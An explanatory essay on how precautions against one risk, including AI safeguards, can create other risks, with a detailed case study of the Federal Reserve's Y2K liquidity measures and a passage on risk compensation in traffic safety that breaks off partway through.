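# When precautions against one AI failure create a different systemic risk

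## How can a precaution create a new risk?

A precaution is a step taken in advance to make a harm less likely or less severe. For artificial intelligence (AI), precautions include safety tests before a company releases a model, limits on who may use it, export controls on the chips used to train it, and laws that determine who pays for damage it causes. A precaution can reduce the harm it targets but raise the chance of a different one, often because people, companies and governments change their behavior in response. Research on these side effects predates AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from medicine, transport safety and environmental regulation.

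An American dispute over airline seats for infants illustrates how a precaution can create a new risk. Children under two may fly free on a parent's lap, and safety advocates have pressed for a rule requiring a seat and a restraint for each infant. The *target risk* is the harm that a precaution is meant to reduce, here the death of an infant in an air accident. A *countervailing risk* is a different harm that the precaution makes more likely or more severe, such as the death of the same infant in a car crash. The two are connected by a *second-order effect*, a consequence that arises because others change their behaviour in response to a measure. In this case, some families would drive rather than buy an extra ticket. The *offset* is the share of a precaution's expected benefit that is lost to such responses. If a seat rule prevented ten deaths in the air and caused four on the road, the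 offset would be 40 percent. A *backfire* occurs when total expected harm is higher with the precaution than without it. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2011), predicted a backfire in this case, concluding that mandatory child seats would add 72 transport deaths over ten years.

A *systemic risk* is the risk of a failure that spreads through many connected parts of a system or hits them at the same time. For example, one faulty software update can stop airlines, banks and hospitals on the same morning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for risks that arise from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy.

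### Comparing total harm with and without a measure

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener turned cases like this into a general method in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). They assembled case studies on subjects from drinking water to fuel economy, and argued that American campaigns against particular risks kept creating new ones. Their method, which they called risk tradeoff analysis (also known as risk-risk analysis), compares total expected harm before and after a measure. To find each total, the analyst multiplies the probability of each failure by the loss it would cause, then adds up the results for every risk that the measure changes.

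Suppose a safeguard for an AI system cuts the chance of one failure from 10 percent to 4 percent. Operators then trust the system with more important work, and the chance of a second, more harmful failure rises from 1 percent to 3 percent.

| | Loss if it happens | Chance before | Chance after | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target failure | 100 | 10% | 4% | 10 | 4 |
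| Other failure | 400 | 1% | 3% | 4 | 12 |
| Total | | | | 14 | 16 |

The safeguard works as intended, but total expected loss rises. An engineer who measured only the target failure would correctly report a 60 percent reduction and miss that increase. In the terms above, the benefit is 6 and the induced harm is 8, so the offset is 133 percent, which counts as a backfire because it exceeds 100 percent.

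Small changes in the figures would change the verdict. If the chance of the second failure had risen to 2.5 percent instead of 3, the totals would tie at 14. If that failure cost 300 instead of 400, they would tie at 13. Rare and expensive failures are also the hardest to estimate, since few or none have happened, so the figures that determine the answer may well be the least reliable ones in the table.

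"Before" means the world without the measure, which has risks of its own. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (*iatrogenic* describes harm caused by medical treatment), gives the example of workers who die cleaning up toxic waste sites. Only the extra deaths count against the clean-up, because the same people would have faced some danger in any other job they took. Wiener also separates countervailing risks from costs. If a hospital spends its budget on one patient, having less for the next is a cost. A drug's side effects are a countervailing risk, because they would harm some patients even if the drug were free and unlimited.

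Such side effects can occur without anyone changing their behaviour. According to government figures that Wiener cites, by 1997 driver-side airbags in American cars had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both devices saved many more lives than they took, but these totals don't show that the passenger airbag protected adults and endangered children. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of Graham and Wiener's book, explains that they used "risk transfer" for cases where the same kind of harm falls on a different group, and "risk transformation" for cases where both the harm and the group change. A measure against AI-assisted crime that left a handful of companies in control of the technology would be a risk transformation, and arithmetic alone would be far from enough to compare the two harms.

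In the airbag case, weaker airbags would have saved some children but lost some adults, which only shifts the tradeoff. A "smart" airbag could save more of both. Wiener calls such options "risk-superior", and looking for them is one of the better reasons to compare the risks at all.

The main objection to the method is that analysts apply it one-sidedly. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Rascoff and Revesz (2002) point out that regulators using it look for harmful side effects but don't count helpful ones, which favours opponents of the rule. Leaving out the helpful effects can reverse the result. Suppose the safeguard in the table also halved the chance of a third failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent, with a loss of 300. The total expected loss would then fall from 20 to 19 with the safeguard, making it worth having.

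### Five routes from a safeguard to a new risk

In AI governance, five routes deserve separate treatment, because the evidence for them differs and so do the remedies.

- **Riskier behaviour:** developers or users who feel protected by a safeguard attempt things they would otherwise have avoided.
- **Displacement:** a restricted activity moves to people, places or methods that the restriction does not cover.
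- **Concentration:** rules that admit only a few organisations, or that only a few can afford to meet, leave the most capable AI systems in those organisations' hands.
- **Moral hazard:** a company that expects an insurer, a liability cap or the state to bear part of a loss takes less care to prevent it.
- **Common-mode failure:** when many AI systems rely on the same safeguard, a single flaw in it can make all of them fail together.

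### Why the last step before a harm is the wrong place to look

For years, analysts divided the risks of AI into misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories pick out only the last step in a causal chain, so the remedies also focus on that step, by punishing the user or improving the engineer. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for harm that comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Technology can change those surroundings, which in turn shape how people build and use it.

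Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced armies to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent reading helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so any danger they created would have fit neither of the older categories.

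In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and the company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A regulator who looked only at the last step before the crash might have ordered better cameras. Requiring a more sensitive brake might have given the engineers a stronger reason to disable it.

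All five routes involve this earlier part of the chain. If a criminal who cannot get help from a restricted AI model turns to an unrestricted one, the resulting crime looks like ordinary misuse, with no sign that the restriction played a part. If a developer skimps on testing because someone else will pay for a failure, the failure looks like an accident. Concentration may involve only a gradual change in who can do what, without any accident or misuse.

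Developers' own plans tend not to cover risks of this kind. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI): misuse, mistakes, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent) and structural risks. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and leaves structural risks aside because they are a much bigger category and each often needs its own approach. That is a sensible scope for a technical document, provided that somebody else addresses the remaining risks.

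Precautions can create new risks because often nobody checks their combined effect. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI rules leave each company to reduce the hazards in its own component, with little check on whether the separate efforts reduce harm overall. The essay compares this to the response to Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Wiener found the same gap in hospitals. In a large study of New York hospital records, 3.7 percent of stays led to an injury from the treatment itself, and 72 percent of those injuries did not come from a physician's error. Wiener put most of the blame on fragmentation, above all on hospital units that failed to share information. He thought government agencies had the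 same weakness, because a measure that one agency adopts can raise a risk that another agency is responsible for.

### Why "this will backfire" is not enough

Opponents of any safeguard can argue that it will bring about the opposite of what its supporters want. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) found this argument in Edmund Burke's attack on the French Revolution, the campaign against the English Poor Laws and American polemics against welfare in the 1980s. Hirschman thought it was attractive partly as a tactic, because critics who cannot decently oppose a popular aim, such as relieving poverty, can endorse the aim and call the measure self-defeating. The argument is also flattering to make, since critics can feel they understand what everyone else has missed.

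Hirschman's 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* grew out of that lecture. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) summarises the book as sorting objections to reform into perversity (the reform worsens the problem it is meant to solve), futility (it has no effect on the problem) and jeopardy (it endangers something else of value). The safeguard in the table is a case of jeopardy, because the target failure does become rarer. Hirschman considered jeopardy a less decisive objection, since the critic has to weigh different kinds of harms and benefits against each other. This helps a regulator, because a critic who says that a safety rule will make AI more dangerous overall has to fill in the table to support that claim.

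Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur, but thought them much rarer than people claimed. He expected that in the typical case, including seat belts, "some positive margin survives the onslaught of the negative side effect". One reason was that governments make policy in small repeated steps and can correct what goes wrong. That is persuasive for a welfare payment or a speed limit, but less so for a measure that an institution takes once, like the Federal Reserve's liquidity precautions of 1999, or for a safeguard against a failure so rare that nobody learns from experience whether it worked.

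Later writers mostly agree with Hirschman about how often precautions backfire. Wiener, who has more reason than most to stress countervailing risks, thought it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm, and warned that some of the published tradeoffs were exaggerated. Hillman (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Legal Backfire*, went further and recommended that lawmakers be suspicious of backfire claims from the start. Critics of the US Endangered Species Act, one of Hillman's cases, say the law speeds up extinctions because landowners who learn of a coming restriction destroy the habitat before it takes effect. Hillman judged this claim seriously deficient. Some owners do have a motive to clear their land, but that does not show how many do so, or how many animals the law saves elsewhere.

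Hirschman similarly argued in an article for The American Prospect that we learn very little about how common a reaction will be by imagining it. His example was a memorandum that listed every way fathers might dodge automatic deductions for child support, from off-the-books jobs to new identities. He added that reformers should still look for such dangers until further searching is no longer worthwhile.

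A claim of backfire therefore needs a mechanism, a size and a comparison with doing nothing. The child-seat dispute shows how much work it takes to establish each. The mechanism is the ticket price, which few people doubt would lead some families to drive. UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* (2003) reports paediatricians' calculation that the rule would start causing more deaths than it prevented if somewhere between 5 and 10 percent of families drove instead of flying. A critic of the FAA told CBS News that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had found no correlation between higher air fares and highway deaths. But the FAA's estimate comes to about seven extra deaths a year, in a country where tens of thousands of people die on the roads. An effect that small could easily fail to show up as a correlation in national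 figures.

The strongest support for the FAA's case is the low risk of doing nothing. When the agency wrote in 2011, airlines had gone more than 17 years without an infant death that a child seat would have prevented. Because there was so little risk left to remove, even a modest shift to driving could outweigh the benefit. The same shift would matter far less if flying were more dangerous.

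## Did the Federal Reserve's precautions against the year 2000 bug feed the stock bubble?

Analysts in the child-seat dispute could count deaths in the air and on the road. It is harder to judge the precautions that the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, took in 1999 against the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Its officials worried that fear of the bug would freeze the markets in which banks and securities firms borrow overnight, so they offered those firms large amounts of emergency credit in advance. The markets didn't freeze, but technology shares rose extremely fast and then collapsed in the spring of 2000. Some investors have blamed the Fed's precautions for the final and most extreme part of the boom. If they are right, the Fed reduced its target risk, a breakdown in short-term lending, but added to a countervailing risk, a stock bubble.

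### How caution threatened the lending markets

A lot of older software stored years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. Sundaresan and Wang (2006), in *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets*, report that financial firms thought the error might cause systems to miscalculate interest, lose stock trades, and shut customers out of their accounts. A bank could test and repair its own systems, but it had no good way to check those of every firm it dealt with. By the spring of 1999, many firms had decided it would be safer to trade less and lend more selectively in the weeks around the new year.

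Each firm's plan was sensible on its own, but together the plans could have caused the breakdown they were meant to guard against. Securities dealers pay for the bonds they hold with money they borrow anew each day. Drossos and Hilton (2000) explain in *The Federal Reserve's Contingency Financing Plan for the Century Date Change* that dealers whose usual lenders cut back their lending would have had to pay exorbitant rates or default, and that difficulties at one firm could have spread rapidly to others.

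On 1 December 1999, Peter Fisher, who managed the Fed's market operations from New York, gave a speech titled *Money Market and the Century Date Change*. He described three stages of awareness among people in finance. They first denied that the bug mattered to them, then tried to avoid all business in December and January. Those who reached the third stage saw that unusual behaviour before the date change was at least as likely to cause trouble as faulty dates. Fisher said he was less interested in whether the computers would work than in how people would react to not knowing. He warned of "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in which traders who expected thin markets would make them thin, so that even a modest shock could do damage.

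Banks were already charging more for loans that ran to the end of 1999. On 28 June, banks in the London market charged each other 13.63 basis points more for a six-month loan than for a three-month one (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Two days later, when a new six-month loan would run to the end of the year, the gap had more than doubled to 28.25. The price of three-month loans jumped in the same way at the end of September. Sundaresan and Wang checked the three previous years and found only small movements at that date.

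Many firms usually sell risky assets in the autumn to make their year-end accounts look better, but in 1999 they hurried to sell in August because they expected the Fed to raise interest rates. The sales unsettled markets over the summer, but Fisher thought they left many firms better able to trade normally in the last quarter. Some of the calm at the new year may therefore have come from luck more than from anything the Fed did.

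By the Federal Reserve's own account, members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, thought a serious disruption quite unlikely but considered the possible cost of a breakdown in financing unacceptably high.

### What the Fed offered

Much of this lending takes the form of a repurchase agreement, or repo. A dealer sells a lender $50 million of bonds today and promises to buy them back tomorrow for slightly more. In effect, the dealer has borrowed $50 million overnight. The difference between the two prices is the interest, about $7,600 at an annual rate of 5.5 percent. If the dealer fails to pay, the lender keeps the bonds.

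When the Fed lends through a repo, it adds money to the account that the dealer's bank holds at the Fed. The balances in these accounts are bank reserves, and the reserves a repo creates disappear when it ends. Too few reserves push up the federal funds rate, at which banks lend reserves to each other overnight, and too many push it down. The Fed used repos to steer this rate towards its target, which was 5.5 percent from mid-November 1999.

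The first new measure was the Special Liquidity Facility, which lent to banks from 1 October 1999 until 7 April 2000. A sound bank could borrow against collateral without first showing that it had tried other lenders, but it had to pay 150 basis points above the target rate. *United States*, a Yale case study of the facility (Leonard 2022), reports that about 70 percent of the comments on the proposal called for a smaller markup. The Fed's board refused because it wanted banks to keep arranging their funding with private lenders. Borrowing peaked at $1.2 billion on 30 December.

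Dealers could not use the facility directly, and banks would not commit to passing the money on to them. So in August the Federal Open Market Committee authorised a second measure, the Standby Financing Facility, to sell options to dealers. Each option gave its holder the right to borrow $50 million overnight from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on a set date, again at 150 basis points above the target.

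Between 20 October and 1 December the New York Fed auctioned these options, which covered three weeks around the new year. Dealers wanted more than the Fed had expected, so it enlarged the sales and added two rounds to the five it had planned. The dealers paid about $6 million for options on $481 billion of loans. That total adds the three weeks together, and on any single day they could have borrowed at most $223 billion. They exercised none of the options, because they could borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

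The remaining changes were to ordinary repos, which supplied far more money than the two facilities did. The New York Fed announced in *Changes in Open Market Operations Procedures in Relation to Year-end Markets* (1999) that repos could last 90 days instead of 60, so a loan made in October could run past the new year. By 1 December the Fed had $37 billion of these longer loans outstanding. It also began to accept mortgage-backed securities as collateral. A few times in the previous five years, dealers had offered too few eligible bonds for the Fed to lend as much as it wanted. With the wider list, they typically offered seven times the amount the Fed wanted to lend, up from four times.

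### Did the options calm the dealers?

Sundaresan and Wang used the auction prices to estimate how worried the dealers were. With a standard option-pricing formula, they calculated how large the swings in overnight rates would have to be to justify each price. Then they compared the results for options covering the new year with those for the week before. Repo rates normally vary 2.03 times as much around the end of a quarter as at other times. In three of the seven auctions the prices implied a ratio of about 2.5, so dealers seem to have expected a worse year-end than usual. By the last auction the ratio had fallen to 1.70, which suggests they then expected a better year-end than usual.

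The next step linked these worries to the market for government bonds. Investors accept a slightly lower yield on the newest Treasury notes because those are the easiest to sell in a hurry, and the gap between new and older notes is a common measure of the *liquidity premium*. It tends to widen when people are afraid of being caught without cash. Sundaresan and Wang modelled the daily gap in this form:

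liquidity premium = effects of auction timing, business borrowing costs and bond supply + β × option ratio + error

Adding the option ratio to the model raised the share of the variation in the premium that it explained from 37 percent to 66 percent. For ten-year notes, β was 8.18, so the fall in the ratio from 2.5 to 1.7 corresponds to a drop of about 6.5 basis points in the premium. For five-year notes, β was 1.87 and the corresponding drop was only about 1.5 basis points. The result also held in a longer sample, from August 1998 to the end of 2000.

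This is decent evidence that the options helped, but there were only seven auctions. The researchers filled in the ratio between auctions with straight lines and held it constant before the first and after the last. Anything else that calmed people over the autumn, such as news that firms had finished repairing their software, would have produced a similar pattern. Drossos and Hilton also use timing to argue that the options helped, because the extra cost of borrowing over the new year fell when the Fed revealed the details of the auctions and again after the early results. They accept that the facility's share of the credit "cannot be established conclusively".

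The relief also had limits. On 30 November, companies outside finance paid 32 basis points more than the US Treasury for a one-month loan, and by 27 December they paid 116 basis points more. Part of the increase arose because a one-month loan taken out in December crosses the new year, while one taken out in November may not. Still, borrowing was expensive for these companies in December, which counts against the view that the Fed had made money abundant for everybody.

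### The case for a link to share prices

Some analysts thought during the boom that the Fed's preparations were helping to raise share prices. Investment Executive's *Money supply soars as Y2K nears* (1999) quotes a Wall Street Journal article of 20 December 1999 that reported their view. M3, the broadest measure of the money supply, had grown at an annual rate of about 18 percent in November, against 5.7 percent in the first half of the year. Banks had also increased their loans for holding securities, which typically go to dealers, by about $28.1 billion since the start of November.

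The market analyst Jim Bianco revived the argument about twenty years later, when the Fed was again lending heavily through repos and denying that this was a stimulus. In *Jim Bianco Says This Is QE, Like Y2K*, he noted that the Nasdaq composite, an index heavy with technology shares, took off on 7 October 1999, which he gives as the day the Fed opened its lending facility. The index fell 25 percent between 7 and 14 April 2000, the week after the facility closed. In late December the Fed had almost $100 billion of repos outstanding, compared with $23 billion a year earlier. Bianco argued that money the Fed injects generally flows to whichever market is doing best, but he accepted that no single factor can explain the stock market.

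The first date is slightly wrong. The facility opened on 1 October, and the New York Fed published the final terms of the options on 7 October. A week's difference hardly matters to the general argument, but it does contradict the claim that the timing matches to the day.

The charge could mean that the Fed supplied too much money, kept interest rates too low, or led investors to believe that it would rescue them from a crash. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

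### Where the money went

Banks wanted far more cash than usual in late 1999, in case their customers rushed to withdraw it. Banks pay for banknotes from the Fed with their reserves, so each order drains reserves from the banking system. The Treasury was also building up its account at the Fed as a precaution, which drained more reserves. In its annual report for 1999, the Federal Reserve says its officials largely foresaw these flows and used repos to replace the lost reserves.

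The New York Fed's *Financial Statements* (2000) allow a rough check on this. The figures are year-end amounts in billions of dollars.

| | 1998 | 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 217.4 | 349.0 | +131.6 |
| of which repos of the new type | – | 140.6 | |
| Banknotes issued | 194.2 | 236.5 | +42.3 |
| The Treasury's account | 6.1 | 28.4 | +22.3 |
| Owed to other Reserve Banks | 5.7 | 69.6 | +64.0 |
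| Banks' deposits | 7.5 | 10.0 | +2.5 |

(The dash does not mean that there were no repos in 1998. The Fed introduced a new way of settling them in October 1999 and recorded the new type separately.)

If the repos had left banks with a lot of spare money, banks' deposits, in the last row, should have risen sharply. They rose by $2.5 billion, or about 2 percent of the increase in total assets, while banknotes and the Treasury's account took up almost $65 billion. The largest change was in what New York owed the other regional Reserve Banks, probably because it conducted the repos for the whole country and much of the money moved on to banks elsewhere. New York's accounts don't show what those banks did with it.

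For the country as a whole, the federal funds rate is a better guide. The Fed paid no interest on reserves in 1999, so banks would have tried to lend out any surplus, and the rate would have dropped. It averaged close to the 5.5 percent target between the November and December meetings and tended to run slightly below it around the new year. The Fed may have oversupplied the banks slightly for a few days, but a surplus large enough to drive the stock market would surely have pushed the rate down much further.

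The jump in M3 looks less alarming when broken into its parts. Banks were borrowing to pay for vault cash as well as new loans, and companies were putting money in funds where they could reach it quickly. They were preparing for trouble, and the cash kept in vaults was not being spent on shares. M3 also grew more slowly in 1999, by 7.5 percent, than in 1998, when it grew by 10.9 percent.

One possible link between the repos and the stock market remains. Dealers who could finance their bonds safely through the new year may have had more room to lend to customers who were buying shares. The $28.1 billion rise in securities loans is consistent with this, but the total doesn't show what the borrowers bought.

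Adding more dates to Bianco's two makes the money explanation weaker still.

| Date | Nasdaq composite | The Fed's measures |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1998 | 2,193 | None yet |
| 30 September 1999 | 2,746 | Announced, but lending facility not yet open |
| 31 December 1999 | 4,069 | Repos near their height |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,049 (peak) | Options expired, extra cash mostly returned |
| 7 April 2000 | 4,446 | Lending facility expires |
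| 14 April 2000 | 3,321 | Lending facility closed |

The excess cash flowed back to the Fed soon after the new year, but the Nasdaq gained another 24 percent by 10 March. It peaked that day, four weeks before the lending facility closed, and had already fallen 12 percent by the time of the closure. On 7 April, banks lost the right to borrow at a penalty rate from a facility that had lent $1.2 billion on its busiest day. Losing that right seems unlikely to have cut the value of technology shares by a quarter within a week.

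Bianco has a better case about the autumn, because something changed in October or November. The Nasdaq rose by 48 percent in the last three months of 1999. Shares were already booming, and 1999 was the fifth year in a row in which all three main US indexes gained more than 10 percent, but the existing boom explains the direction of the rise better than its speed.

Investors who had worried about a financial breakdown at the new year were worrying less by November, and shares are worth more when a disaster becomes less likely. If the Fed's measures brought about some of that relief, then some of the rise in share prices was a benefit of the precaution. A chart that shows the repos and the Nasdaq climbing together can't distinguish this benefit from a bubble, or rule out that something else caused both to rise. Comparing countries would not help much either, because the Bank of Canada and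 the Bank of England took similar precautions that autumn.

Relief alone can't explain the boom, though. Over 1999, the price investors paid for each dollar of Nasdaq companies' past year's earnings rose from about $80 to about $200. Removing a small risk of a lending freeze cannot justify an increase that large. The Fed's economists thought investors were counting on tremendous growth in technology companies' earnings, and that expectation seems a more likely cause of the boom than a few months of extra repos.

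### The postponed rate rise

The Fed raised its target rate by a quarter of a point in June, August and again in November 1999 to restrain an economy that it thought was growing too fast. On 21 December it left the rate unchanged. The Federal Reserve (1999) repeated its concern about inflation but said that the focus of policy until the next meeting "must be ensuring a smooth transition into the Year 2000".

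The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1999) record that members saw "little cost in deferring consideration of a policy tightening action", since they could deal with inflation at their meeting in early February. A few would have preferred at least to signal that a rate rise was likely, but most wanted to avoid anything that traders might misread in the weeks around the date change.

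CNNfn's *Fed steady as Y2K looms* (1999) reported that economists had expected the Fed to leave the rate alone, but most had also expected a hint of further rises and were surprised when none came. The Nasdaq soared that day. The Southeast Missourian (1999) also reported that the stock market surged on the decision to skip a fourth increase.

Of the three possible links between the Fed's precautions and the bubble, this one has the best support in the record. Officials wrote that Y2K was a reason to delay raising interest rates, and share prices rose as soon as they announced the delay. The minutes also list other reasons for waiting, such as seeing how the earlier increases were working, so Y2K may not have been decisive.

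Even if the Fed delayed a rate increase because of the year 2000 bug, the effect on share prices was probably small. The Fed raised its target by a quarter of a point on 2 February 2000, six weeks after its December meeting. A speculator who had borrowed $1 million to buy shares would have saved about $300 in interest over that time. Traders did not expect the delay to last long, either. The yield on three-month Treasury bills rose by 18 basis points in the first three weeks of January, and the Cleveland Fed (2000) thought this might reflect an expected increase in February. Longer-term interest rates, which should matter more for the value of shares, had been climbing sharply since early November, when the Nasdaq was rising fastest.

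The decision to pause on 21 December also came too late to have caused most of the autumn's gains, though it might have prolonged the boom by a few weeks. The committee had hinted at the pause at its November meeting, when it spoke of waiting until early in the new year before considering further action. But it raised the rate at that same meeting, which would normally discourage a bubble.

### Did investors count on a rescue?

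A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, however far the market falls. Investors joked about a "Greenspan put", meaning that if share prices fell far enough, the Fed under its chairman Alan Greenspan would step in with lower interest rates or easy credit. They had some reason to think so, because the Fed had cut rates three times between September and November 1998, after financial crises in Russia and Asia, and shares had recovered strongly. Such a belief can encourage investors to take more risk because they expect to be protected from losses, a problem known as moral hazard.

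The precautions of 1999 could have strengthened this belief even if the Fed had lent nothing. In December the committee's members were anxious to preserve confidence that the Fed was "fully prepared to provide whatever liquidity would be needed". Fisher described the options as "flood insurance" for dealers and hoped they would encourage dealers to go on buying and selling as usual. The Fed was deliberately asking firms to take risks they would otherwise have avoided, and a critic can fairly ask whether it also encouraged risks it did not intend.

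Taken literally, the promise offered nothing to people who owned technology shares. The options were useful only if overnight borrowing became extremely expensive, and dealers could exercise them only on a few dates around the new year. They would have paid nothing if share prices had crashed but the repo market had been unaffected. But investors may have reasoned that if the Fed would go to this much trouble over a computer bug, it might well do the same for a falling stock market.

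This explanation fits the timing poorly. Beliefs should change when news arrives, and the Fed announced the lending facility on 20 July and both the options and the changes to its repos on 8 September. People at the New York Fed told Leonard that the lending facility had most of its effect through the announcement itself. Yet share prices were roughly flat from May to August and then fell into October. Rising interest rates may have been holding shares down, or investors may have taken the promise seriously only after the auctions began, but allowing for either possibility makes the theory harder to test.

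More than half of the shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost value in 1999, which is also odd if the Fed's supposed safety net was lifting the market. This doesn't refute the theory, because a promise of rescue should be worth most to the owners of the riskiest shares. But it does suggest that enthusiasm for technology drove much of the bubble.

The prices of put options on share indexes in the weeks around each announcement might provide better evidence, because investors who expected the Fed to stop a crash should have been willing to pay less for insurance against one. Surveys of what investors believed at the time would also help. Without such evidence, the Greenspan put is harder to confirm or rule out than the other two explanations, because it could have had a large effect without leaving a trace in bank reserves or the Fed's minutes.

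Estimating the offset would also require knowing how much harm the precautions prevented, and the New York Fed's *Report from the President* concedes that no one can say with certainty how markets would have behaved if the Fed had done less. Dealers paid only about $6 million for the options, but that sum is a poor measure of what a freeze would have cost everyone else. Because the stock bubble was so large, even a slight contribution to it might have cost a good deal. The evidence suggests a small side effect but does not establish that the precautions were worth it.

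### What kept the side effects small

The Fed could have lent the same money on much looser terms. Its main defence was the penalty rate, set 150 basis points above the target rate. Between May 1991 and October 1999 the overnight repo rate had never risen more than 145 basis points above the target, so dealers would have had reason to use the options only in a worse squeeze than any in that period.

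Some banks had warned that a penalty rate would deter borrowers until their problems had become acute. The final figures are more reassuring, although they also suggest that the rate was less of a deterrent than it looked. In 14 cases, an institution borrowed from the lending facility for more than ten days in a row. The Fed later inferred that these were sound institutions that might not have had cheaper credit elsewhere. Larger banks sometimes borrowed there on days when reserves were scarce, which helped keep the market rate from rising further.

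Repos add reserves only until the loan is repaid. The Fed timed many of its longer loans to end early in 2000, and it set a closing date for both facilities before they opened. Anyone considering buying shares with the borrowed money therefore knew roughly when they would have to repay it. Two other changes lasted longer. The Fed had approved the wider range of collateral only until April 2000 but then extended it to the end of that year, and it had made the 90-day limit on repos permanent from the start.

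The New York Fed also had a plan to drain reserves if dealers used their options. It could cut back its ordinary repos, or temporarily remove reserves by selling bonds to dealers and agreeing to buy them back later. Leonard, in a companion study of the options, reports that officials thought they could support the market in this way without lasting effects on the federal funds rate. The plan would have worked best if only a few firms had needed help. In a general panic, dealers might have refused to give up their cash, and the Fed was prepared to leave the extra reserves in place until the panic passed. That was a reasonable choice, but it made the protection against excess reserves weakest in the emergency for which the Fed had sold the options.

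The decision of 21 December to postpone a rate increase had none of these features. Banks had to pay extra to use the lending facility, but the postponement benefited everyone who borrowed at short-term rates, whether or not Y2K threatened them. Its only limit was the committee's intention to reconsider in February.

If investors did learn from 1999 that the Fed would provide for them in advance, they kept expecting it to do so after the Special Liquidity Facility closed. When the Fed reformed its regular lending to banks in 2003, it copied the facility's main features, and during the financial crisis later that decade it sold dealers another set of options, again with none exercised. Each of these may have been a good decision.

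## Do people take more risks when they are better protected?

The Federal Reserve took its precautions against the year 2000 bug only once, so nobody can compare investors who felt protected by them with investors who did not. Traffic offers much better evidence, because millions of people drive, governments have introduced safety rules at different times in different places, and police record deaths. Most research on *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because one is or feels better protected, therefore comes from traffic. Researchers have since looked for it among cyclists, drug users and people at risk of HIV, and have begun to study related behaviour among people who use AI.

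### Two theories of the careless driver

*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) traces the idea that protection encourages risk-taking to 1938, when Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes would not in themselves make driving any safer. They thought a driver would soon learn how quickly the car could now stop and leave a smaller gap to match.

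The economist Sam Peltzman turned this into a theory in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Drivers want to be safe, but they also want what Peltzman called "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. A safety device makes a given amount of intensity less dangerous, so a rational driver will want more of it. The theory predicts that this will offset some of the added safety, but not whether it will offset a little or all of it.

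In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) made the much stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk a population is willing to accept. He argued that people compare the danger they feel with the danger they accept and adjust their behaviour until the two match, much as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. The level they accept depends on what they expect to gain and lose from safe and unsafe behaviour (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011). On this theory, a seat belt or a wider road reduces accidents only temporarily. Lasting improvement requires changing how much risk people accept, for example by rewarding them for years of driving without a crash.

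Wilde's favourite example was Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their old level within about a year. The case for the theory in Wilde, Robertson and Pless's *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* is that drivers were extra careful until they realised the new arrangement was less dangerous than they had feared. The temporary fall is good evidence that people respond to the danger they feel. But deaths would also have returned to normal if drivers had no fixed level of accepted risk and simply got used to driving on the right.

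The theory is also hard to test, because nobody has found a way to measure accepted risk separately from the accidents it is supposed to explain. Maheshri and Winston (2026) report in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that the rate of car deaths in the United States fell by an average of 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010. That compounds to a fall of about 94 percent over the 90 years. Wilde's defenders can reply that Americans came to accept far less risk during that time, but a theory that can fit a change that large gives a regulator little guidance.

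### How much of the benefit survives?

A small model shows what separates a mild offset from a complete one. Suppose a driver chooses a speed *x*. Driving at that speed brings a benefit *B(x)*, the chance of an accident is *ax²*, and an accident costs the driver *L*. The driver picks the speed that makes this as large as possible:

B(x) − ax²L

At the best speed, the benefit of going slightly faster just equals the extra expected loss:

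B′(x) = 2aLx

When a safety device halves *a*, the chance of an accident would also halve if drivers kept to their old speed. How they change their speed depends on the shape of *B*.

If the benefit is linear, *B(x) = x*, the best speed is 1/(2aL), so a device that halves *a* doubles the best speed. The probability of an accident is proportional to the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it. The device only halves it, so accidents become twice as likely as before.

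If the benefit is logarithmic, *B(x) = ln x*, the condition becomes 1/x = 2aLx, which rearranges to ax² = 1/(2L). Since ax² is the chance of an accident, that chance doesn't depend on *a* once the driver has adjusted their speed. The driver speeds up by 41 percent, which cancels the device's entire safety benefit.

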